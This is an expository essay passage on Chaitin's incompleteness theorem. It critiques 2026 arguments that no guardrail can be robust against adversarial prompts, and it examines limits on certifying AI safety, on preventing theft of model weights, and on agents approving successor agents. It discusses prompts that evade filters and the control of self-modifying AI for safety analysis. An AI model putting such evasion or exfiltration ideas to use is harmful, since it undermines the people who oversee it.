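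### Which programs set the limit

Raatikainen also argued that the constant is the number r of the first program that never halts but that T cannot prove never halts.

The constant is at least r. For every program numbered below r, if the program halts, T proves what it outputs by tracing the run, and if it never halts, T proves that it doesn't halt. There is an x that none of these programs outputs, and T proves that none of them outputs it, so T proves "N(x) > r − 1".

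The converse is that the constant is at most r. Raatikainen reasoned that since T can't rule out that program r halts, it can't rule out that program r halts with output x, whatever x is. T would then never prove "N(x) > r". Ibuka, Kikuchi and Kikyo (2008), in *On Characteristic Constants of Theories Defined by Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a gap in this argument. T may be unable to prove that a program runs forever, but able to prove that it would not output 0 if it halted. For example, they modify programs to write a 1 just before stopping. The modified programs halt exactly when the originals do, but T can prove that none of them outputs 0. If the modified versions of programs 0 to r + 1,000 take the first places in the list, the first unprovable non-halting program is still number r, but T proves N(0) > r + 1,000. The constant can exceed r by any amount.

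T proves "N(x) > k" exactly when it proves that none of the programs from 0 to k outputs x. So the constant is the first point in the list at which, for every x, T can't rule out that some program up to that point outputs x. The same program can serve for every x. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that there is a program p that PA cannot prove to behave differently from any other program. For example, p can search for a proof in PA that p behaves differently from some program q, and run q if it finds one. If p found such a proof, it would behave exactly like q, and PA could prove this, so if PA is consistent there is no such proof. p therefore runs forever, but for any given x, PA can't rule out that p outputs x. The length of p is therefore an upper limit on PA's constant.

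Raatikainen's formula needs this correction, but his main point stands. The constant depends on where certain troublesome programs come in the list, and the designer of the programming language chooses their positions.

### Weak theories with high constants

Salehi notes that, in any one language, a theory T that proves everything U proves has a constant at least as high as U's. But the constants can be equal even if T is far stronger, and if neither theory includes the other, the weaker one can have the higher constant.

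Raatikainen's example compares Q with second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. He adds to Q finitely many true statements that particular programs never halt, all provable in second-order arithmetic, and chooses enough of them to give the enlarged Q the same constant as second-order arithmetic. He then adds one more such statement, which second-order arithmetic cannot prove, and this raises the enlarged Q's constant above that of second-order arithmetic.

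These calculations assume that the constant equals r, but a simpler version does not. Let m be the constant of second-order arithmetic in some ordinary language. By definition, second-order arithmetic proves "K(x) > m − 1" for some x. Adding this statement to Q gives a theory whose constant is also m. The constant is at least m because of the new axiom, and at most m because second-order arithmetic proves everything the new theory does. If we instead add a true statement "K(y) > m", which nearly every long string y satisfies, the constant is higher than m. A 1968 result of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Levy implies that neither theory proves all the axioms of PA, let alone much of ordinary mathematics.

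The complexity of a theory's axioms does not determine its constant either. Raatikainen points out that adding many definitions to Q makes its axioms much more complex, but the theory proves no new facts about numbers and its constant stays the same. Stronger theories also don't generally need more complex axioms. Second-order arithmetic is easier to write down than most of the weaker subsystems logicians study, and the axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of simple computable functions, appear more complex than those of ZFC.

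In 1989 van Lambalgen complained that nobody knew whether the constant of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) was higher than that of PA. Raatikainen replied that the question has no definite answer until one chooses a coding. *Kolmogorov complexity and characteristic constants of formal theories of arithmetic* (2011) shows that a theory T has a higher constant than S under some coding exactly when T proves a statement with the form of a safety claim that S does not prove. If S also proves a statement of this form that T does not, another coding gives S the higher constant. ZF proves that PA is consistent, so its constant is higher than PA's under some codings, although Raatikainen's construction makes the two equal under others.

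### The bound that Chaitin's proof gives

The figure of about 20,030 in the worked example, like the estimate of 100,000, is an upper bound on the characteristic constant, which may be smaller. It comes from the length of the search program in Chaitin's proof. Raatikainen divides that program into four parts: an instruction to search, a generator for the proofs of T, a test for statements of the form "K(x) > n", and a routine that extracts x and prints it. Only the generator contains T's axioms and rules, so writing the test more briefly would reduce this bound without changing T.

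Raatikainen thinks the fatal mistake in the usual interpretation is to take this sufficient number for the smallest one. No algorithm finds the smallest one for every theory. His proof again equates the constant with r, but the following proof doesn't. Let c be Q's constant, and choose a string y for which "K(y) > c" is true. For any program P, let T(P) be the theory that has the axioms of Q and, if P ever halts, the extra axiom "K(y) > c". A program can list these axioms by listing Q's while it runs P, and adding the extra one if P halts. The constant of T(P) is higher than c if P halts, and equal to c if it doesn't. An algorithm that found the constant of every theory would therefore decide halting, which no algorithm can do.

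One can still approach the constant from below by looking for proofs of "K(x) > n" for larger and larger n, but in general there is no way to tell when one has found the largest provable n.

### Chaitin's 7,581 bits and Solovay's machine

Chaitin's *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer* (1995) gives an exact figure for a related limit. The halting probability, Ω, is the probability that a universal machine eventually stops if it reads its program one bit at a time and a coin toss supplies each bit. Chaitin based his machine on a dialect of the programming language LISP that he had designed for the purpose. He measured a theory's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that lists its theorems, and found that a theory with a complexity of N bits can determine at most N + 7,581 bits of this machine's Ω.

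An audience member asked whether the 7,581 depended on the choice of formal system. Chaitin answered that it depended on the choice of universal machine. The corresponding figure for a later machine of his, with a similar definition of complexity, was 15,328.

That later figure appears in Solovay (1999), *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*. The paper's main result is that the true number of bits can be far below Chaitin's bound. Solovay's universal machine treats an input beginning with 0 as a program for a standard universal machine, so it can still run every program. If the input begins with 1, it searches for a ZFC proof of the value of some digit of its own Ω. If it finds one, it tries to make the proved value wrong by halting on an extra input.

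Suppose the first proof the machine found in ZFC showed that the first binary digit of Ω is 0, which means that Ω is less than ½. The machine would then halt whenever the first coin toss gave 1, which has probability ½. It also halts on some inputs beginning with 0, so Ω would be more than ½. If the first proof showed instead that the digit is 1, the machine would never halt on an input beginning with 1, and Ω would be less than ½. Either proof would give the wrong digit. Solovay shows that the same is true of every digit, so ZFC determines none of them, provided that it never proves that a non-halting program halts.

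But anyone who accepts that ZFC meets this condition can easily find the first digit. The search never succeeds, so the machine never halts on an input beginning with 1, and the digit is 0. ZFC proves this once we add the condition as an axiom.

*Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) extended the result to the Ω of any universal machine. Each such Ω is also the halting probability of another universal machine, for which ZFC (if what it proves about numbers is true) can determine at most the run of 1s at the start. Chaitin knew that his Ω begins with seven 1s. How many digits ZFC can determine therefore depends on the machine used to define Ω, even when the value of Ω is the same.

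### Complexity as an upper bound

In March 2001, Joe Shipman defended Chaitin on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, saying that the strength of theories ultimately depends on their algorithmic information content. Raatikainen (2001), in *Re: Chaitin*, objected that Shipman himself had said some very strong theories seem to have simpler axioms than much weaker ones. Shipman answered that he meant only that a theory's information content gives an upper bound on its strength.

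The characteristic constant of a theory T is at most the complexity of T plus a number that depends only on the language, because Chaitin's search program can contain the shortest description of T. For example, if that number is 10,000, a theory with a description of 20,000 bits has a constant of at most 30,000. Raatikainen allowed that something like an upper bound might hold but doubted that it was interesting, since the length of a finite list of axioms would also give one. Only finitely many theories have descriptions of a given length, so any numerical measure of strength has a maximum among them. The bound is also not very informative about the theories people use, because PA and ZFC both have short descriptions but differ greatly in strength.

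Shipman had also suggested measuring a theory by the length of its shortest set of axioms, written in ordinary logic. He thought PA and ZFC each seem simpler by that measure than any stronger consistent theory. Raatikainen agreed, but said this notion differs from algorithmic complexity.

The best evidence for Chaitin's view comes from the work of Bienvenu and colleagues on well-chosen axioms, which Porter used in his unsuccessful defence. Let s be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, for which K(s) ≥ n, and add this fact about s to PA. Every n-bit string before s has a program shorter than n bits, so we can run all programs shorter than n bits until they have output all of these strings. Let B be the number of steps this takes. Any program shorter than n bits by more than a fixed margin must halt within B steps or run forever. If it halted later, we could use its running time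 as a long enough wait for all the earlier strings to appear, and so find s. The program would then give a description of s in fewer than n bits, which is impossible because K(s) ≥ n.

PA can carry out this argument. With the new axiom, PA can therefore prove every true safety claim whose complexity is at least a fixed margin below n, by running the search for a bad outcome for B steps. The enlarged theory's constant also stays within a fixed margin of n, so for theories of this kind, a higher constant does mean the theory can prove more safety claims.

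A theory with a higher constant can still fail to prove a safety result that a theory with a lower constant proves. Suppose we toss a coin a million times to get a string x, and add the axiom "K(x) ≥ 999,000" to PA. The axiom is almost certainly true, and it gives the new theory a constant of at least 999,000, nearly ten times the rough limit of 100,000 for ZFC. ZFC proves that the version of Z that searches PA for a contradiction is safe. By the result of Bienvenu and colleagues on random axioms, the probability that the new theory also proves this is at most 1 in 2^1000.

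Chaitin's limit is real once we choose a theory and a language, but we cannot infer from its value which of two theories can prove more, or how large an AI system either can handle.

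## Two proofs that apply Chaitin's theorem to AI

In 2026 two papers used Chaitin's proof to argue that no fixed set of rules can make AI systems safe. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* applied the proof to guardrails, the filters developers use to stop a chatbot from acting on forbidden requests. Hasan applied it to verifiers that check whether an AI system has complied with a policy. Each paper contains a true theorem about Kolmogorov complexity but draws a conclusion about safety that does not follow from it.

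### The theorem behind NIST's announcement

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. On 9 June NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get past the guardrails. According to NIST, there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules, and someone only has to find it.

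The preprint, which Vassilev (2025) posted under the same title, begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. An organisation has a policy Π, and Γ is the set of prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker C takes a statement T and a candidate proof p, and returns 1 exactly when T is true and p proves it. Theorem 2 says that for every checker there is a truth T, about something that Π forbids, such that

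C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In other words, the checker cannot prove T. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

Before stating the theorem, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as an example of such a truth. The proof instead uses "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This is the statement K(x) > n from Chaitin's theorem. The proof does not show that truths like Vassilev's example can be unprovable, so the theorem is not about recognising forbidden prompts.

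Vassilev first argues that Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. A policy that forbids one exact string is an exception, but most realistic policies are not like that. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so infinitely many forbidden prompts x have K(x) > n. Vassilev then describes an algorithm that searches the forbidden prompts and the possible proofs until it finds a proof that K(x) > n for some forbidden x, and outputs that x. This is Chaitin's search program, restricted to forbidden prompts. For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, so, as in Chaitin's theorem, it never finds such a proof.

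Suppose an airline's chatbot must block every prompt containing the word "refund". A filter can enforce this policy perfectly by reading the prompt. Let x be "refund" followed by a million random bits. The complexity of x is almost certainly above 30,000, but with the illustrative figures used earlier, the checker cannot prove this. Theorem 2 therefore holds for the airline's policy, yet the filter blocks x after reading its first word, because whether x is forbidden does not depend on how hard it is to compress. The same proof also works for the prompts the airline allows, since there are infinitely many of those too and the checker cannot prove that any of them is very complex.

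Even an unprovable truth of the right kind would not show that a prompt can evade the guardrails. Vassilev calls guardrails "checkers", but a guardrail has to block or allow a prompt, not prove something about it. If a filter could not prove that x is forbidden, x would get through only if the filter allowed everything it could not prove to be forbidden. A filter with the opposite default would block x. Vassilev also defines Γ as containing only prompts that the policy blocks, so a prompt that evades the policy is not in Γ, and the proof does not apply to it. The argument makes more sense if Γ is the set of prompts that the organisation *wants* to block, but the other problems remain.

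### A perfect filter inside the proof

Vassilev's algorithm includes an instruction to go through every prompt in Γ up to a given length. The proof requires the algorithm to have a fixed length apart from the number n, so it must contain a fixed program that lists exactly the forbidden prompts up to that length. Anyone with that program would have a perfect filter, because they could judge a prompt by listing all the forbidden prompts up to its length and checking whether it is on the list. So the proof as written assumes that a perfect filter exists, which NIST says is impossible. If no such listing program exists for some policy, the algorithm cannot be written.

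This is easy to fix by searching through all strings, as Chaitin did, and Theorem 2 still holds. But the repaired proof uses no fact about the policy except that it forbids infinitely many prompts.

NIST's headline claim also has a simple counterexample. A single guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails, and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Vassilev's definition of alignment excludes this filter because an aligned system must also process acceptable prompts, but the proof of Theorem 2 never uses that requirement. If the proof established that every filter lets some forbidden prompt through, this would have to hold for the filter that blocks everything, which is impossible.

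Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a theorem that includes both requirements. They call a guard that inspects a language model's outputs exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if some program can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Such a program is itself an exact guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids a string w. We can search for a prompt and a sequence of random choices that make the model output w, then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always succeeds, so this procedure decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a program could correct a finite number of errors by looking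 them up in a table.

Whether a perfect filter exists therefore depends on the policy. Amer and colleagues note that one exists for a ban on a list of phrases. No perfect filter exists for a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action, for the same reason that Alfonseca and colleagues' Harm function cannot exist. There is also no perfect filter for a policy that blocks every false sentence of arithmetic and passes every true one.

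Vassilev also argues, more informally, that a finite set of rules cannot deal with the unlimited number of ways to hide harmful intent in ordinary language. But one rule can cover infinitely many prompts, as the airline's does. Ambiguity is a more serious difficulty. Vassilev's example is a request to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use, which might be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for instructions. If a student and a thief send exactly the same words, no filter that sees only the words can treat them differently, however much computing power it has. The filter lacks information about the sender, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Chaitin's is about that kind of limit.

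### When prompts have a maximum length

Real systems only accept prompts that fit in their context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, so there are only finitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev's Theorem 3 makes the same claim for these systems. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the programs of up to n bits output all the forbidden prompts or only some of them.

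If programs of length at most n output all the forbidden prompts, then K(x) > n is false for every forbidden prompt x. Vassilev observes that the checker does not prove this statement and concludes that the theorem is satisfied. But the theorem is about true statements that the checker cannot prove, and a checker should not prove false ones anyway.

If programs of at most n bits output only some of the forbidden prompts, K(x) > n is true for at least one forbidden prompt. Vassilev then argues, as before, that the search algorithm becomes much shorter than n bits as n grows. But n cannot keep growing in this case, because a program slightly longer than a prompt can print that prompt. Once n is a little larger than the window's size in bits, K(x) > n is false for every prompt that fits.

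For a large window, part of the argument works if we choose a particular n. A window of a million tokens, at about four characters each, holds roughly 32 million bits. Nearly all strings of that length that begin with "refund" have a complexity above 30,000, and the theory in our example cannot prove this for any of them. But Theorem 3 is supposed to hold for *every* checker, and it does not for truths of the form K(x) > n. Only finitely many prompts fit in the window, and K(x) > n is true of each of them for only finitely many n. We can add all these true statements to Robinson arithmetic (Q) as axioms, and the resulting theory is sound and proves them all. Chaitin's theorem still applies to this theory, but its characteristic constant is at least as high as the complexity of the most complex forbidden prompt. Nobody could compile the list of axioms, since no program can compute K, but Theorem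 3 is supposed to cover even checkers that are hard to find.

A perfect filter for the window exists in the same sense, as a finite list of forbidden prompts. Amer and colleagues make this point about outputs of limited length, and add that if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take the length limit and work out the right filter. Vassilev remarks that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern context window, which is a good reason to distrust any claim to have tested a system completely. But being unable to test every prompt does not prevent the airline from knowing that its filter works on all the prompts in the window.

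Two further theorems in the preprint extend the argument from forbidden prompts to all prompts. Vassilev concludes that there are truths that AI systems "will never be able to prove". For an ideal system with a fixed checker, this follows from Chaitin's theorem. But the unprovable truths depend on the checker, so the theorem does not show that any particular truth is unprovable for every AI system, or that a system could not prove it after adopting a stronger theory.

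In the abstract of the published article, Vassilev no longer describes the result as extending Gödel's theorem to AI, but still claims "information-theoretic limitations". The index terms include "string length" and "proof of theorem", so the published proof probably still relies on program lengths. In a later announcement, NIST did present the proof as an extension of Gödel's logic. Press reports such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim that a successful prompt always exists. There seems to be no published reply disputing the proof.

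### What Hasan's corollary leaves out

Hasan, who credits Vassilev's work as a key inspiration, sets out the argument more explicitly. A string x encodes a single interaction, consisting of an input z, the system's output y and a policy Π. P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. A verifier is a sound formal theory T, and it certifies x by proving P(x). Hasan also makes a "richness assumption" that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the m-bit strings satisfy P. Since fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have a complexity below m − d, some compliant strings of each such length have a complexity of at least m − d.

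Hasan's Theorem 1 is that, for all sufficiently large n, there is no x for which T proves

P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is true because a theory that proves "A and B" also proves B, so T would have to prove K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. This argument holds whatever P means, and it does not need the richness assumption.

Hasan then states as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. Hasan defines certifying a case as proving P(x), so the corollary no longer requires a proof of "K(x) > n", which was the only part of the statement that Chaitin's theorem prevents T from proving.

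A simple policy is a counterexample. Let P(x) mean that x begins with 0. Exactly half of the m-bit strings satisfy P, so the richness assumption holds with d = 1. Theorem 1 also holds, as it does for any P. But whenever P(x) is true, it is easy to prove by checking the first digit of x. A verifier that does this certifies every compliant string, including those it cannot prove to be complex.

The same thing happens with the policies Hasan has in mind, such as minimum stopping distances for self-driving cars. Suppose x records a camera image, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the car's decision, and the policy requires the car to brake if the distance is below 30 metres. The image might contain ten million bits of random noise, which makes x extremely complex, but we need only the distance and the decision to prove that the car complied. More generally, if a program can decide whether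 P(x) is true, Q can prove each true case by tracing the program's run. Hasan's cases each involve one input and one output, so they do not have the infinite range of inputs that makes ordinary safety claims difficult to prove.

The corollary's conclusion is correct for some policies. If y is a program and the policy requires that it never do harm on any input, no sound verifier certifies every compliant case. But this is the gap claim, which follows from the halting problem and does not depend on how complex the cases are. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how small a missed program can be. For any sound verifier of n bits, a variant of Fenner's program Search does something forbidden only if it finds the verifier's certificate that the variant is safe. This variant is safe but never certified, and its length is n bits plus a constant.

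Certification can still succeed above n. The program that adds 2s and 4s according to a million stored random bits can be far longer than the verifier and still have an easy proof. Pérez-Acle also tested checkers on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem was atypical and came from programs designed to cause it.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof π to each case, so that the verifier only has to check it:

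x = ⟨z, y, Π, π⟩

If π is a proof in T, then T already proves P(x), so this is not one of the cases that T cannot certify under the corollary. If T has no proof, there is nothing to attach unless π uses a stronger theory. The verifier would then have to accept that theory, and the corollary would apply equally to the enlarged verifier. Hasan suggests succinct cryptographic proofs, which let a computer confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it. These are useful if a program can calculate whether the output complied, but then every compliant case already has a proof in Q. Attached proofs can save a great deal of work, which is reason enough to want a system's developers to provide them.

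### Claims that no shorter program exists

Chaitin's theorem limits safety claims about the shortest possible description of something. Suppose a developer argues that a system has no hidden functions because it is the shortest program that can do its job. The developer would need to prove that the system meets its specification and that no shorter program does.

Let M be a program that searches for a proof in the theory that some program longer than 30,000 bits is the shortest one for its task, and then behaves exactly like the program it has found. With our illustrative figures, M is a little over 20,000 bits long. If M found such a proof about a system S, M would do the same job as S and be shorter, so S would not be the shortest program. A consistent theory of this size therefore cannot prove that any program longer than 30,000 bits is the shortest one for its task. (The task's specification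 must cover only what the program does, not how fast it does it.) The developer may still be able to prove that the system is safe. Chaitin's theorem does not rule out a direct proof that the system never does some specified bad thing, which would be more useful than a proof that it is as short as possible.

As another example, suppose a company tries to prevent the theft of an AI model by limiting the data that can leave its computers to a total of n bits. It claims that nobody can send out an exact copy of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. If a thief can send any program, and the receiver has an ordinary computer but no other information about the model, the claim is that K(x) > n, where x is the file of weights. If n is a billion, a theory like the one in our example cannot prove this. The company also cannot rely on the probabilities that apply to coin tosses, because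 the weights came from training. A program that contained the training data and repeated the training exactly would output the same weights, and it might be much shorter than the file.

Such claims become decidable if we add a time limit. We can find out whether any program of up to n bits outputs x within t steps by running each one for t steps. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs, so this takes at most about 2^(n+1) × t steps. With n = 40 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 2 × 10^18 steps, which a thousand processors could complete in under a month at a billion steps per second each. Every extra bit doubles the work, and with n = 100 the same processors would need almost 10^17 years. If no program outputs x in time, a record of all these runs can be turned into a proof in Q, but nobody could write down or check a proof that long.

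Sometimes there are shortcuts, but encryption suggests that they are not always available. If we encrypt a file of zeros with a good modern cipher, the result looks random, although a short program containing the cipher and a 256-bit key can produce it quickly. As far as anyone knows, a person without the key would have to try about 2^256 keys to discover that such a program exists. The claim with a time limit is often the one that matters in practice, since a thief who needs a billion years to unpack the weights cannot use the model, but proving that claim may still take far too much computation.

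### Evidence for continuous monitoring

NIST uses Vassilev's proof to recommend that developers employ red teams to find adversarial prompts before attackers do, update the guardrails as they learn of new attacks, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the proof does little to support it. A finite set of guardrails is still finite after an update, so the theorem applies to it equally and gives no reason to expect the update to help. Vassilev's goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford, but the theorem doesn't address cost, so it can't be used to check whether developers have met that goal.

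Experience is a better reason to keep testing. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described writing paper after paper showing that other people's published defences did not work. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in 2025 in which Zou and colleagues found that prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. These results show that existing defences fail when people try to break them, which a proof that some unspecified prompt can get past a defence does not show.

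Evidence can also help determine how much monitoring is worth paying for. Amer and colleagues consider a system in which a proportion α of uses come from attackers, who obtain a forbidden output with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one use in a thousand is an attack, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use. Better guardrails reduce σ, and containing the damage reduces λ.

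Amer and colleagues' theorem about undecidable policies does not give a value for σ or for the average error in ordinary use. A guard that is wrong about infinitely many strings may be wrong only about strings that hardly ever occur. They also show that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although there may be no general method for finding it. But attackers do not follow a fixed pattern of use. A red team's estimate of σ applies only to attackers who use similar methods, so it can go out of date as soon as somebody invents a new method. This is a reason to keep testing even when the policy is decidable and a perfect filter is possible, because the installed filter may still have mistakes.

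## Systems that must trust their own proofs or their successors

Incompleteness directly limits at least one kind of AI design. Suppose a system acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe, and it can hand over to a faster system that follows the same rule. To prove the new system safe in the obvious way, the first system would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. A consistent theory cannot prove this about itself, so the first system cannot approve the new one this way, even though both follow the same rule.

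### Löb's theorem

A theory T has self-trust for a statement φ if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a theory has self-trust only for statements it can already prove:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

This holds for every formal theory that contains Peano arithmetic (PA) and expresses "T proves φ" in the standard way. To prove it, let P be a program that searches the proofs of T for a proof of "if P halts, then φ", and halts if it finds one. (By Kleene's theorem, P can refer to its own text.)

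1. If P halts, T proves "if P halts, then φ", because P has found the proof. T also proves that P halts, by tracing the finite run. So T proves φ.
2. T can reproduce this reasoning, so T proves "if P halts, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, this means that T proves "if P halts, then φ".
4. That is the statement P is searching for, so P finds a proof and halts. By step 1, T proves φ.

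For example, PA proves "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", but only because it proves that 1 + 1 = 2 anyway. PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true" either. Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts that second conditional.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". T proves that 0 and 1 differ, so it also proves that "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

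### An agent that approves its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The online article *Tiling Agents* says that an agent tiles itself if it creates similar agents, which create similar agents in turn, in a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent A takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of Safe(b), the claim that b never leads to the bad outcome. A is considering whether to hand over to B, which searches for proofs faster but has the same rule. By reading B's program, A can prove in T:

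if B does b, then T proves Safe(b).

To approve B, A has to prove:

if B does b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", and A needs it for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for a particular b only if it already proves Safe(b). If T proved the implication for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, including actions that it also proves unsafe, and so would be inconsistent. A could prove Safe(b) for each action that B will take, but then it would be doing B's work in advance.

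The problem disappears if B uses a weaker theory than A. A consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic (Q) never proves a false safety claim, and T can reproduce the argument for this. So Con(T) supplies the missing step, and an agent that reasons in T + Con(T) can approve a successor that reasons in T. (This works because Safe(b) has the form of a safety claim. For a goal such as "the repair is eventually finished", the agent needs a stronger axiom, like the reflection principle that Feferman used.)

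The successor then has the same problem with its own successor. In Turing's sequence of theories, where each theory adds the consistency of the one before, an agent with T(5) can approve a successor with T(4), and so on down to T(0). An agent with T(0) cannot approve any successor in this way. An agent with T(ω) can approve a successor with T(1,000,000), but at most a million more generations can follow. The chain ends after finitely many generations wherever it starts, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

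A million generations may be more than anyone needs, and if T(0) is PA, even the last agent can probably prove most of what software verification requires. But it is odd that a system that keeps improving in other ways must give up an axiom at every step. Other approaches to the obstacle try to avoid this.

### Approving a rule instead of every conclusion

People who accept T generally also accept Con(T), and they can use it to approve infinitely many generations of agents at once. Suppose the first agent takes only actions that T proves safe, and hands over only to agents that follow this same two-part rule. By induction, all its successors follow the rule too. People can therefore prove in T + Con(T) that no agent in the line ever causes the bad outcome. Every agent can keep using T.

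The drawback is that the agents follow a handover rule that people justified beforehand in a stronger theory, instead of proving their successors safe. If a proposed successor uses a new axiom, for example, the rule doesn't allow the change, so the agent has to refuse or ask its designers.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built, has a rule like this for replacing its own proof checker. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how it works. Milawa starts with a simple checker, about 800 lines of code in the programming language Lisp, that accepts only proofs written out in full. A user can install a new checker with a command called "switch", but must first prove what Davis and Myreen call a fidelity claim. Roughly, this claim is:

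For every proof the new checker accepts, the original checker accepts some proof of the same conclusion.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving this, because the claim is only that a proof exists, not that its conclusion is true. Once the user has proved the claim, Milawa starts to accept whatever the new checker accepts. That step is an instruction in Milawa's code, so it doesn't need to be a theorem of Milawa's logic.

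The rule requires slightly more of the theory than consistency. A consistent but unsound theory might prove, falsely, that it proves 0 = 1. It would then also prove that it proves everything, and therefore that a checker that accepts any text at all is faithful. Davis and Myreen avoid this problem by defining, for each new kind of step, a function that writes out the full proof, and showing that the original checker accepts the result. The claim that the checker accepts the result has the same form as a safety claim, so a consistent theory can prove it only if it is true.

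Milawa goes through eleven levels of checker in this way. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, one of which replaces eight steps of the original checker with one. By Level 11, one step can stand for a whole sequence of proof-finding methods. The full series of proofs contains 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. To measure the benefit, Davis and Myreen wrote the same moderately difficult proof for each level. The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The Level 2 version took almost nine hours to check, and the Level 11 version, about 300 times smaller, took less than three minutes.

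But Level 11 doesn't prove anything that Level 1 could not prove in principle. An AI system with the same rule could keep adopting much faster ways of reasoning indefinitely, but it could never adopt a stronger theory. If the original theory was inconsistent, every later version would be inconsistent too.

### Proof assistants that verify proof assistants

The fidelity claims show that the later checkers are as trustworthy as the first one. Davis and Myreen divide trust in the original program into three claims: that its logic is sound, that its source code follows the logic, and that the underlying software runs the code correctly. They proved all three in another proof assistant, HOL4. Their final theorem states that Milawa, down to the machine code that runs it, never proves anything false. This theorem implies that Milawa's logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem nobody could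 have proved it in Milawa. HOL4 can prove it because HOL4's logic is stronger.

HOL Light poses a harder problem because its logic is essentially the same as HOL4's. John Harrison dealt with this in 2006 by adding an axiom about large sets. Using only HOL Light's ordinary logic, he also proved that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which asserts that there are infinitely many objects. So one can either slightly strengthen the theory used for the proof or slightly weaken the theory being proved consistent.

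CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a more recent project that built a new implementation of HOL Light and proved in HOL4 that it is sound down to its machine code. This proof also has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, which the shared logic doesn't supply.

The extra assumption concerns only the soundness of the logic. Whether the source code follows the logic, and whether the machine runs the code correctly, are ordinary questions about programs, and Gödel's second theorem does not prevent a proof assistant from settling them for its own code. Mistakes are also more likely in the code and its execution than in the logic. While verifying Milawa, Davis and Myreen found two minor bugs that many careful readers had missed, although the code was deliberately short and simple. Neither bug seemed to allow a false theorem, but both were programming errors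 that no new axiom would have revealed. A user who already believes the logic is consistent therefore has good reason to assume it in a proof that rules out bugs in the code.

### Direct proofs and probabilities

An agent can also approve a successor without relying on the successor's proofs. For example, T proves that a successor limited to the payment system described earlier never transfers more than $100 at once, regardless of its beliefs or reasoning. Löb's theorem is irrelevant because this argument doesn't assume that T's theorems are true. But the argument establishes only limits built into the design, and doesn't show that the successor will spend the money sensibly.

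Alternatively, the old agent could keep control over actions and check the new one's proofs. If the successor sends a proof of Safe(b) in T, the old agent has its own proof that b is safe and can allow the action under its original rule. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the pair could still be far more capable than the old agent alone. But the old agent must keep running indefinitely, and the new one must wait for its permission before each action.

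Another possibility is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent could give 99% probability to "if T proves φ, then φ" without being able to prove φ. The best-known method with this kind of self-trust comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016). The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates for longer. In the long run, if it supposes that its later probability for a statement will be at least 90%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now.

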